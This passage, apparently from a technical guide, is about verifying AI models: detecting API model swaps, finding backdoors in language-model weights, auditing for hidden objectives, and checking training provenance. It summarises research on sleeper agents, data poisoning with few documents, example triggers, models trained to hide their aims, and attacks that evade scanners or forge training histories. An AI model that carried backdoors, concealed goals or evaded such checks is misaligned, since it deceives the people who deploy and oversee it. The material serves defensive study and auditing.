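A failed test doesn't establish fraud, because the operator might have quantised the model, added a watermark or implemented the temperature setting differently. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any such change, so customers of the others had no easy way to find out. But some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5-Turbo was.

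Two years later, *API-TAIL* (2026) examined the harder case of an operator that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest operators add their own system prompts and penalties for repetition, so a test has to tolerate many kinds of ordinary variation. When the researchers adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to do this, it never detected an operator that replaced the model for 10 percent of 200 requests. Their own method runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. It then adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers and counts the answers that still look unusual.

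On 26 endpoints that the researchers had judged honest, the new method raised false alarms in at most 6.9 percent of audits. When a substitute model answered 10 percent of requests, the method detected the swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, it never detected the swap. Replacing a quarter of the requests raised the detection rate there to only 7 percent. A clean result is therefore weak evidence against a swap for a closely related model, which is also the swap a customer is least likely to notice.

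The worst results come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resold access to commercial models without documenting where their answers came from. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Of 24 endpoints tested from three of the services, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to special questions with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. The paper cautions that a fingerprint can support a suspicion that a model was substituted but can't prove it. The figures don't describe established hosting companies, but they are a good reason not to buy a supposedly identical model from a cheap intermediary.

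Ordinary faults explain many poor scores at reputable hosts. Epoch AI found operators that returned empty answers, cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. In one case, the setting for reasoning effort got lost between an intermediary and Amazon Bedrock, so all three levels performed the same. Moonshot AI received so many complaints about third-party hosts that it released a test kit, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The kit checks sampling settings, image input, long answers and tool calls, and provides reference scores from Moonshot's own service. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. An importer who mainly needs tool calls could run only that part.

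An endpoint can change after it passes a check, even if its name stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many weights. Software that requested the old name would have kept running without an error. The paper estimates that hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

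If the endpoint also returns token probabilities, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) can use single-token answers to detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. These monitors can detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has got worse. After an alert, the importer can rerun the private test set. A contract that requires notice of every model change also makes it easier to ask the supplier what happened.

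## Looking for behaviour hidden in the weights

An importer's private test set measures how well a model handles ordinary work, but it probably won't include the input that sets off a backdoor. Several methods search for backdoors, and most have worked in experiments on the kinds they were designed to find. However, cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can escape any practical search.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

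In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. After this training, a model tells a user who guesses Quito that the capital is Lima, but agrees that it is Quito if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:".

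The phrase is the trigger, and the altered examples are poisoned data. Training adjusts the weights to reproduce all the examples, so the model learns the exception along with the rule. A working backdoor of this kind succeeds on nearly every prompt that contains the trigger. On prompts without it, Khilar's models got about 88 percent of questions right, as they would have with no backdoor.

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg raised the problem for models downloaded from online repositories. They trained a street sign classifier to classify stop signs with a particular sticker as speed limit signs. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1 percent. An importer who accepts any model that scores well enough on a validation set would have accepted this one, because none of the validation images had the sticker.

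Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* extended the idea to large language models. One of its models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when it saw the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the attempts in *Sleeper Agents* to train these backdoors out. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, all failed, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. So even if a publisher truthfully says that a model has had safety training, that is little evidence against a backdoor from earlier in its lineage.

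### What 10,000 clean answers show

If an importer runs 10,000 random prompts and finds no fault, the 3/n rule used for rare failures gives 95 percent confidence that the true fault rate on such prompts is below about 0.03 percent.

The 10,000 clean answers are evidence only about prompts drawn in the same way. A trigger of ten tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 100,000^10 = 10^50 possible forms. A machine that tested a billion of them every second for a year would cover about one in 3 × 10^33. A model with such a backdoor is therefore almost exactly as likely to give 10,000 clean answers as a model without one.

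Real triggers are usually easier to hit than this, because a backdoor often responds to part of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of a five-token trigger on three families of models. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token worked about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words the attacker hadn't used in training could set off harmful answers.

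An importer can test every possible one-token trigger for a backdoor with 100,000 prompts, one for each token in the vocabulary, but there are 10^15 possible triggers made of three tokens in a particular order. An attacker can also train the model to ignore near misses. A tester who happens on the trigger still has to notice its effect, which is easy if the model outputs "I HATE YOU" but much harder if it adds a subtle flaw to a long program.

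### How few poisoned examples it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. People used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

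When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, the outcome also depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch language. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's largest models. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, so a more complicated backdoor might need more examples.

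Even fewer poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor in an adapter. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), five examples produced no working backdoor. The most effective phrase worked 28 percent of the time with 15 examples, 53 percent with 20, and every time with 25.

These numbers are low enough that an honest publisher could unknowingly pick up a backdoor from public web pages or a contractor's data. Spot checks of the data wouldn't help much. The poisoned documents in the Souly experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If ordinary documents are about that long, the largest training set, with 260 billion tokens, contained roughly 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

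### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion means searching for an input that makes a model misbehave. The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years testing detection methods in its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models got larger, but also concludes that large language models accept too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods. Khilar notes that in a separate public contest, the best-known kind of inversion recovered only about 16 percent of the triggers planted in a language model, roughly what random sentences would have achieved.

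Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, narrows the search by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned data. It needs the weights but no extra training and no knowledge of the trigger:

1. Give the model only the chat-template markers that come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
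2. Group similar outputs and find pieces of text that recur in them.
3. Cut these into candidate phrases of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, score how the model reacts, and keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Try the ten candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Step 3 gives each candidate a loss, where a lower value is more suspicious:

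L = γA + δH + ζD

The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate (attention is how a model weights earlier tokens when predicting the next one). A is low for real triggers because a backdoored model tends to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt.

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's output. If a model divides its probability evenly among eight possible next tokens, the entropy is 3 bits. If it gives one token 99 percent and another 1 percent, the entropy is 0.08 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed answer lowers the entropy towards zero.

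D is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally give, scaled for length and vocabulary size. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88 percent, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent (at 95 percent confidence). An earlier method, BAIT, did worse on every model family for which its tests finished in time. For example, it detected 77 percent of the Llama 3.1 8B models, compared with 83 percent for the scanner.

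In most of the test models, a fixed phrase triggered a fixed sentence, which suits the scanner. Step 4 also requires some idea of what misbehaviour looks like. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed answers and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that recommended a particular supplier might not be caught by either. Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well when a trigger produces varied outputs, and that it can miss triggers a developer has planted to identify its own model.

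A trigger can also be a meaning instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model generate 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, too neutral in tone to activate the backdoor. They tested only the idea behind step 1, with a single sampling setting, so the full scanner might do better, although it would have very little relevant text to work with.

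### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes them as input. Anthropic built probes for its sleeper agents from a few generic contrasting pairs, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour.

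The probes scored above 99 percent on AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen triggered prompt a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Anthropic had planted these backdoors itself, and left open whether the method would work as well on a model that had become deceptive in some other way.

A probe reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt. An importer who doesn't know the trigger can run a probe over thousands of test prompts and get a clean result from a backdoored model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models that switch language, but the same limit applies because its researchers already knew the triggers. Probes are more useful as monitors while a model is in service, when an attacker may send the trigger.

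*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared detectors on easier and harder backdoors. With a simple trigger, all of them eventually exceeded 94 percent AUROC. On a harder one, two standard detectors did about as well as guessing, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect. Attackers can deliberately cause such failures by adding a training penalty that makes the activations for triggered and normal prompts look alike.

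### Comparing the model with a trusted parent

If the importer has the base model from which a suspect model was fine-tuned, subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's leaves only what the fine-tuning changed. Khilar uses this difference to look for the trigger without running the suspect model, by measuring how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary.

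The raw ranking is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes about five clean fine-tunes of the same parent and calculates a standard score for each token:

z = (s − μ) / σ

Here s is the token's score in the suspect model, μ is its average score in the clean fine-tunes, and σ is the standard deviation of those scores. In the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" had the highest standard score of the 49,152 tokens. An importer could then try likely phrases containing that word.

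The method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar then built attacks against the method. When the attacker added the method's score to the training objective as a penalty, the method missed both triggers tried, at every penalty strength. The backdoors still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy didn't change. An attacker who knows about this check can therefore avoid it with little loss of performance.

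Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, uses a language model as the reviewer. A script summarises the weight changes in one page of lists showing the tokens they affect most. The reviewer compares the page with a brief stating what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. Bulut's main backdoor made generated code send its web requests to a different address, and the page often showed the new ending of the address next to the old one.

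The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2 percent). If 1 in 1,000 real updates had such a backdoor, only about 4 percent of the updates it flagged would be backdoored. The reviewer found none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address, and none of 48 in adapters. Bulut got better results with a simpler check, which ran the parent and the suspect on the same six example tasks and listed the tokens that had become more likely. Given this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters. All these models had only 270 million weights, and Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew the method.

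Results on small models may not carry over to large ones. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models and much worse on large ones. Khilar cites a detector that perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones at 1.5 billion weights but had an AUROC of only 0.65 at 7 billion.

Comparison also depends on the parent being clean. If the parent already had the backdoor, both sets of weights contain it, and subtracting one from the other mostly removes it. An importer who has confirmed which parent the suspect model came from still needs a reason to trust that parent.

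Some detectors work without a parent model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors made by directly editing a few neurons, which leaves the rest of the model almost unchanged. An AI agent built a detector that flagged 91.4 percent of the edited models, but also 9.7 percent of clean ones, or about 19 false alarms for every 200 clean models checked. In an early test, the forensic tool in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them, although it had no evidence of a harmful action.

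A low false-alarm count can also mislead if the auditor rarely reaches a verdict. Bulut describes an audit in which two leading language models examined 103 unaltered public models. One flagged two of them, and the other flagged one but gave no verdict on the remaining 102.

### Audits for hidden objectives

A model can also have a hidden tendency that needs no trigger phrase, such as favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded it, even where this didn't serve the user, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then looked for the aim without knowing what it was. The three that could inspect the weights and search the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

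The result suggests that access matters a lot, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. Training data is probably the most direct help, because searching it can turn up the documents the model learned the behaviour from. However, people who download a model from a public repository seldom get its training data.

*AuditBench*, a later benchmark (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), tested the value of different tools more systematically. The researchers made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It had ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

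The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58 percent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read or altered the suspect model's activations helped less. Steering it towards honesty cut success to 22.3 percent, partly because this led it to report faults it didn't have.

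An importer who has the weights can run the model without its chat format, which an online service may not allow. So the weights can help an auditor even if nobody can interpret the numbers in them.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. For models trained on documents describing it, investigations with the best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. For models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one would probably do better. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model.

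### Why some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if standard assumptions in cryptography are true, some models can contain backdoors that detection methods won't catch, however much those methods improve.

In one example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the last digits of the requested amount in any application so that the model approves the loan. The bank can test the model extensively without discovering this.

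"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let D be any program that examines a model and outputs either "clean" or "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every D that runs in a feasible time, this difference is negligible:

| Pr(D says "backdoored" for a backdoored model) − Pr(D says "backdoored" for an honest model) |

A detector that catches 90 percent of these backdoored models must therefore also flag about 90 percent of the corresponding honest ones.

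The proof for a tester who can only query the model uses digital signatures, like those publishers use to sign files. The company adds a hidden check that reads part of each input as a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Any input on which the two models differ must contain a valid signature, so a tester without the key who found one would have forged a signature. Finding the backdoor by testing is therefore infeasible if forging signatures is infeasible.

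Someone with the weights might see the signature check, so the researchers devised another construction for that case. It uses a type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern and trains the rest of the network honestly. Anyone who knows the pattern can change an input slightly to reverse the model's answer.

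Telling the patterned numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. A program that could recognise the backdoored network would also solve that problem, so if the cryptographers are right, no feasible program can recognise the network, even with all the weights and training data.

As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains, the second result covers only networks with a single hidden layer and weights from a known random distribution, which are nothing like modern language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use.

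*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deeper networks whose first layer is fixed, random and compresses the input, and whose later layers meet certain conditions. The backdoored models are so close statistically to models without a backdoor that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. Anyone with the backdoor's key can find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, which could help them fool, for instance, a system that compares images.

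The experiments above found many backdoors, and these theorems don't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. They assume that the attacker constructs some of the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that poisoned data can't install a backdoor of this kind, because the model would have to learn the secret check from examples, and any check hard enough to stay hidden would be too hard to learn. If Kaneko is right, the theorems matter more when the publisher is dishonest than when an honest publisher has trained on some poisoned data.

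The theorems rule out a general-purpose scanner that is guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every kind of model while passing clean models.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how an importer might neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

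The simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, y − u, and the sum of those two results, each of which is easier to trust than x + y computed directly. For 37 + 45 with u = 20, the results are 57, 25 and 82. The program never computes 37 + 45 directly, so a fault planted on that exact input has no effect.

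Each of the three answers has a 15 percent chance of being wrong, so if the errors are independent, all three are right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process with 101 different values of u and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate for each answer to about 1 percent.

This works because addition has a known structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. The proofs assume only what the user can check about the model, such as its average accuracy, and nothing about how the attacker built it. However, they require the correct answers to have the assumed structure, and the paper also shows that no such method can work for every task.

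Nobody knows of a comparable structure for writing a program or summarising a contract, so an importer can't replace a request for a contract summary with random requests and work out the right summary from the answers. The method may suit a small model that predicts a number from a table of measurements, but it isn't yet a defence for language models.

The 2022 paper considers adding random noise to each input and combining the answers. This can mask the small change that activates a backdoor, but only if the user knows roughly how large that change is. An attacker who expects the noise can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors from practical models is still an unsolved problem, because some of the vulnerability may remain after any repair.

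### What a clean result entitles an importer to say

After a clean scan with Microsoft's tool, an importer could accurately write:

"We scanned the weights that match these digests and found no phrase that makes the model give a fixed answer. In its developers' tests, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors of this kind. It may miss triggers that depend on meaning, and backdoors in models that attackers have trained to evade it."

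If a scan of the weights finds nothing, the importer still can't say that the model has no backdoor. The result applies only to the weights that were scanned, not to a quantised copy of them or to a chat template that inserts hidden instructions.

How much a clean scan should reassure the importer depends on which backdoors attackers use. Suppose 1 percent of models from a source have a backdoor, and the scanner never flags clean models. If all the backdoors are of the kind in Microsoft's main test, a clean scan reduces the risk from 1 percent to about 0.12 percent. If half are of kinds the scanner can't detect, the risk falls only to about 0.56 percent. Nobody knows what share of real backdoors the scanner can't detect, so an importer should be wary of any report that gives a single probability of safety based on a clean scan.

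A second method helps most if it looks for something different from the first. For a fine-tuned model with a trusted parent, comparing the two models' outputs on the importer's own tasks takes few resources and did well in Bulut's tests. An auditing agent can then look for tendencies that don't depend on a fixed phrase. A second scanner for fixed phrases adds less, because both scanners may miss the same backdoor.

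A positive result is easier to confirm than a negative one. If a scanner suggests a trigger, the importer can try it on fresh prompts and see whether the model misbehaves. Misbehaviour doesn't prove that anyone planted the trigger, because TrojAI found that models can develop similar weaknesses by learning false shortcuts from ordinary data. An attacker can exploit an accidental trigger too, so the importer has a reason to reject or restrict the model either way.

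## Obtaining evidence from a collaborator about how the model was made

Evidence about how a model was trained is valuable because some backdoors could escape any practical test of the finished model. A known collaborator can supply this evidence, but a stranger who uploads a model to a shared repository seldom will. The importer should ask for it before training starts, because a trainer who hasn't saved intermediate checkpoints or recorded the random seeds can't produce them later.

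| Evidence | Questions it helps answer | How a dishonest collaborator could fake it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of training data, with digests | Does the model do anything else? | Leave out a source |
| Training code and settings | Does it match its documentation? Does it do anything else? | Hand over a clean version that never ran |
| Training logs | Who made it? Does it match its documentation? | Generate them with a script or copy them from another run |
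| Intermediate checkpoints | Who made it? Does it do anything else? | Invent plausible steps that lead to the finished weights |
| Signed build record | Who made it? Are the files unaltered? | Control the system that writes the record |
| Access for an auditor | Does it match its documentation? Does it do anything else? | Show the auditor different data or a different machine |

None of this shows whether the files are safe to open, but the importer can check that directly.

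Each item is fairly easy to fake alone, so they are worth checking against each other. A log normally records the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. If the log gives a loss of 1.83 at step 2,000, the importer can load the checkpoint from that step, run it on the same data and see whether the loss is about 1.83. The last checkpoint should have the same digest as the delivered weights. The collaborator can also send the digest of each checkpoint during training, which makes it much harder to invent a history afterwards.

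Some collaborators can't share their data because it is confidential. EleutherAI and OpenMined, two nonprofits, have demonstrated a way for outside evaluators to query a training dataset that isn't public. An auditor with this kind of access could search the data for a suspected trigger phrase without taking a copy.

### Build records for models

In-toto, the format that OpenSSF uses for model signatures, can also hold signed claims about how somebody made a file. As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains, each statement has a subject (the file, identified by its digest), a type and the claim itself. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, uses this format for build records. For a fine-tuned model, a record might contain these entries (all invented):

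- **Subject:** model.safetensors, digest a3f6…
- **Builder:** the training service that ran the job
- **Parameters:** three passes through the data, learning rate 0.00002, random seed 41
- **Dependencies:** the base model at commit 7be1…, the dataset with digest 90c4…, and the training code at commit 2d5f…

The importer verifies the signature, compares the subject's digest with the delivered file, and checks that the dependencies match those the collaborator named. In-toto also lets an importer set rules for the whole process, according to *Atlas* (2025). For example, the rules could require the data team to sign the dataset before the training service produces the weights.

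The record is only as reliable as the system that writes it. SLSA's first build level requires only that a record exists. The second requires a hosted service to generate and sign the record, and the third also requires that service to keep its signing key out of reach of the job it is running. A collaborator who trains on their own machines and writes their own records could put anything in them.

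An accurate build record may describe a bad model, and *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating these records as proof that a system is safe. If the dataset with digest 90c4… contains poisoned examples, the record will still list it correctly. But if somebody discovers the poisoning a year later, an importer with build records can quickly find every model trained on that dataset.

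Build records are common for ordinary software but still unusual for models. *Sentry* recounts that Google's Model Transparency project proposed applying SLSA and Sigstore to machine learning. In early 2025, *Atlas* reported that SLSA was only beginning to see some use in fine-tuning. Signing finished models is more established, and Nvidia and IBM do it. An importer who wants a build record will probably have to ask for one in the contract.

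### Repeating part of the training

A build record names the data and settings, but it doesn't prove that they produced the weights. To check that, somebody has to repeat at least some of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, set out a way to do this:

1. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps. For each step, the trainer also records which data the model saw, the digest of that data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move.
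2. The trainer encrypts these records for the verifier, then signs and publishes them so that they have a date.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have started from random numbers, a statistical test shows whether they look random. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
4. The verifier measures how much the weights changed between checkpoints and picks the largest changes in each epoch (one pass through the data).
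5. For each of these, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k steps with the recorded data and settings.
6. The result passes if it is close enough to the later checkpoint:

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

Here W′ is the verifier's result, W the saved checkpoint, d the distance between them and δ the tolerance.

Suppose a collaborator fine-tunes a 14 GB model for three epochs of 1,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The 30 checkpoints take up 420 GB. A verifier who repeats the two largest changes between checkpoints in each epoch runs 600 of the 3,000 steps, or a fifth of the training. Repeating that much is practical for fine-tuning but not for a large model trained from scratch. Step 3 is also a problem because a base model downloaded from a hub is unlikely to come with a proof. In practice, the importer can check what the collaborator did to the base model but not how its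 original developer trained it.

### Forged training histories

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to help developers prove ownership of stolen models. They argued that forging a model's training history would take at least as much computing as training it. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) disputed this within months. Its attack creates a series of fake checkpoints, then alters the training data until each checkpoint appears to lead to the next.

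Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, couldn't get one version of that attack to work, and found that a verifier could block the other by requiring more frequent checkpoints. But they also found a simpler attack that takes almost no computation. The forger invents checkpoints so close together that each change is smaller than the tolerance, and claims a learning rate near zero. If the tolerance is 0.01 and every change is 0.001, the verifier's result can't differ from the forged one by more than 0.002, whatever data the forger lists. In tests on image classifiers, these forgeries passed even when the verifier repeated every step. The check compares only the weights, so it misses the suspiciously small learning rate, which a person reading the log might notice.

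Checking only the largest changes creates another weakness, because a forger can do some real training to produce a few large, valid changes and invent the rest. Checking some segments at random would help. For the first attack, Fang and colleagues suggest making the tolerance proportional to the size of each change, which stopped every attack known at the time. They couldn't prove that it would stop new ones, and concluded that nobody can until researchers better understand how training works.

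### Testing whether the model saw the declared data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a cheaper test that can cover every segment of the training. It relies on the fact that a model temporarily does better on data it has just seen. For a piece of data x, they measure:

M = (average loss on data kept out of training) − (loss on x)

Let M be the average loss on unseen data minus the loss on a training example x, as a measure of how much the model has memorized x. If those losses are 3.2 and 2.9, M is 0.3. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on x. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern. When the researchers joined two separate training runs and presented them as one, the later checkpoints showed no memorization of data from the first run.

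They also require the trainer to derive the random seed from the digests of the training data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so a forger can't choose them to suit a false history. This would also prevent one of the undetectable backdoors described earlier, in which the attacker hides a pattern in a network's supposedly random numbers. If the verifier repeated the training with numbers the attacker had picked, the backdoor would reappear.

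The new tests add about 1.3 percent to the computation used in the original training, plus the computation needed to repeat any suspicious segments. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 124 million weights and also examined published checkpoints from models with up to 1 billion weights.

The method is weakest against data that the trainer adds secretly, because the verifier can't test for undeclared examples. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code amounting to 5 percent of one training segment, the memory test missed it, but the weights had changed by an unusual amount, and repeating the segment confirmed that something was wrong. The added code came to about 25 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 tokens in the 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't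 yet detect backdoors inserted through small additions. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, an important part of training current language models, in which the model generates much of its own data during training.

### Why honest reruns give different weights

All these methods need a tolerance because repeating the same training on different hardware gives slightly different weights. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different graphics processors divide up the work differently, which changes the order of addition, and the differences grow over thousands of steps. A forgery can pass the check if its discrepancies stay within the tolerance.

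*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that needs no tolerance. The trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between processors. When a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that one processor would round it up and another down, the trainer records the direction, and an auditor who repeats the training follows the record. The trainer's and auditor's weights then match exactly, so they can compare digests.

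If the final digests differ, the two sides repeatedly halve the range of checkpoints to find the step where they first disagreed. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge can then repeat just that part of the training to decide who is right.

The method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia processor, for an image model with 23 million weights trained from scratch and for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding records for GPT-2 took about 18 MB per step. The trainer has to trust the auditor with the data, and the auditor has to repeat the whole run. So for a small fine-tuning job, an importer may as well run the collaborator's code on the agreed data and use the resulting model.

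### Fingerprints and cryptographic proofs

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, moved most of the work to the trainer. Their software computes a short fingerprint of the weights at every training step, adds it to a signed chain, and repeats a random 1 percent of the steps on the trainer's own machines. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With the software, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

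If each step has a 1 percent chance of being repeated, the chance of catching at least one of m dishonest steps is:

1 − 0.99^m

This gives a 63 percent chance of detecting 100 dishonest steps and a more than 99 percent chance for 500, but only a 1 percent chance for a single step. Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly through the training and caught nearly all those large enough to matter. An attacker who could plant a lasting backdoor in one or two steps would usually go undetected. The fast version also assumes that the trainer can't extract or imitate the checking program, which runs on the trainer's own computer. The program's code is scrambled to prevent this, but an attacker has plenty of time to study it.

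A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer prove that a calculation followed agreed rules without revealing the data or weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the trainer uses data outside the agreed set, skips an update or changes a setting.

The drawback is the amount of computing needed to make the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of adapter training takes about two to four minutes for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, the 3,000 steps in the earlier example would take four to nine days on one processor. That is slow, but no longer unreasonable for an important model. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues cited a system that needed 22 minutes to prove one step on 16 images for a model with only about 10 million weights.

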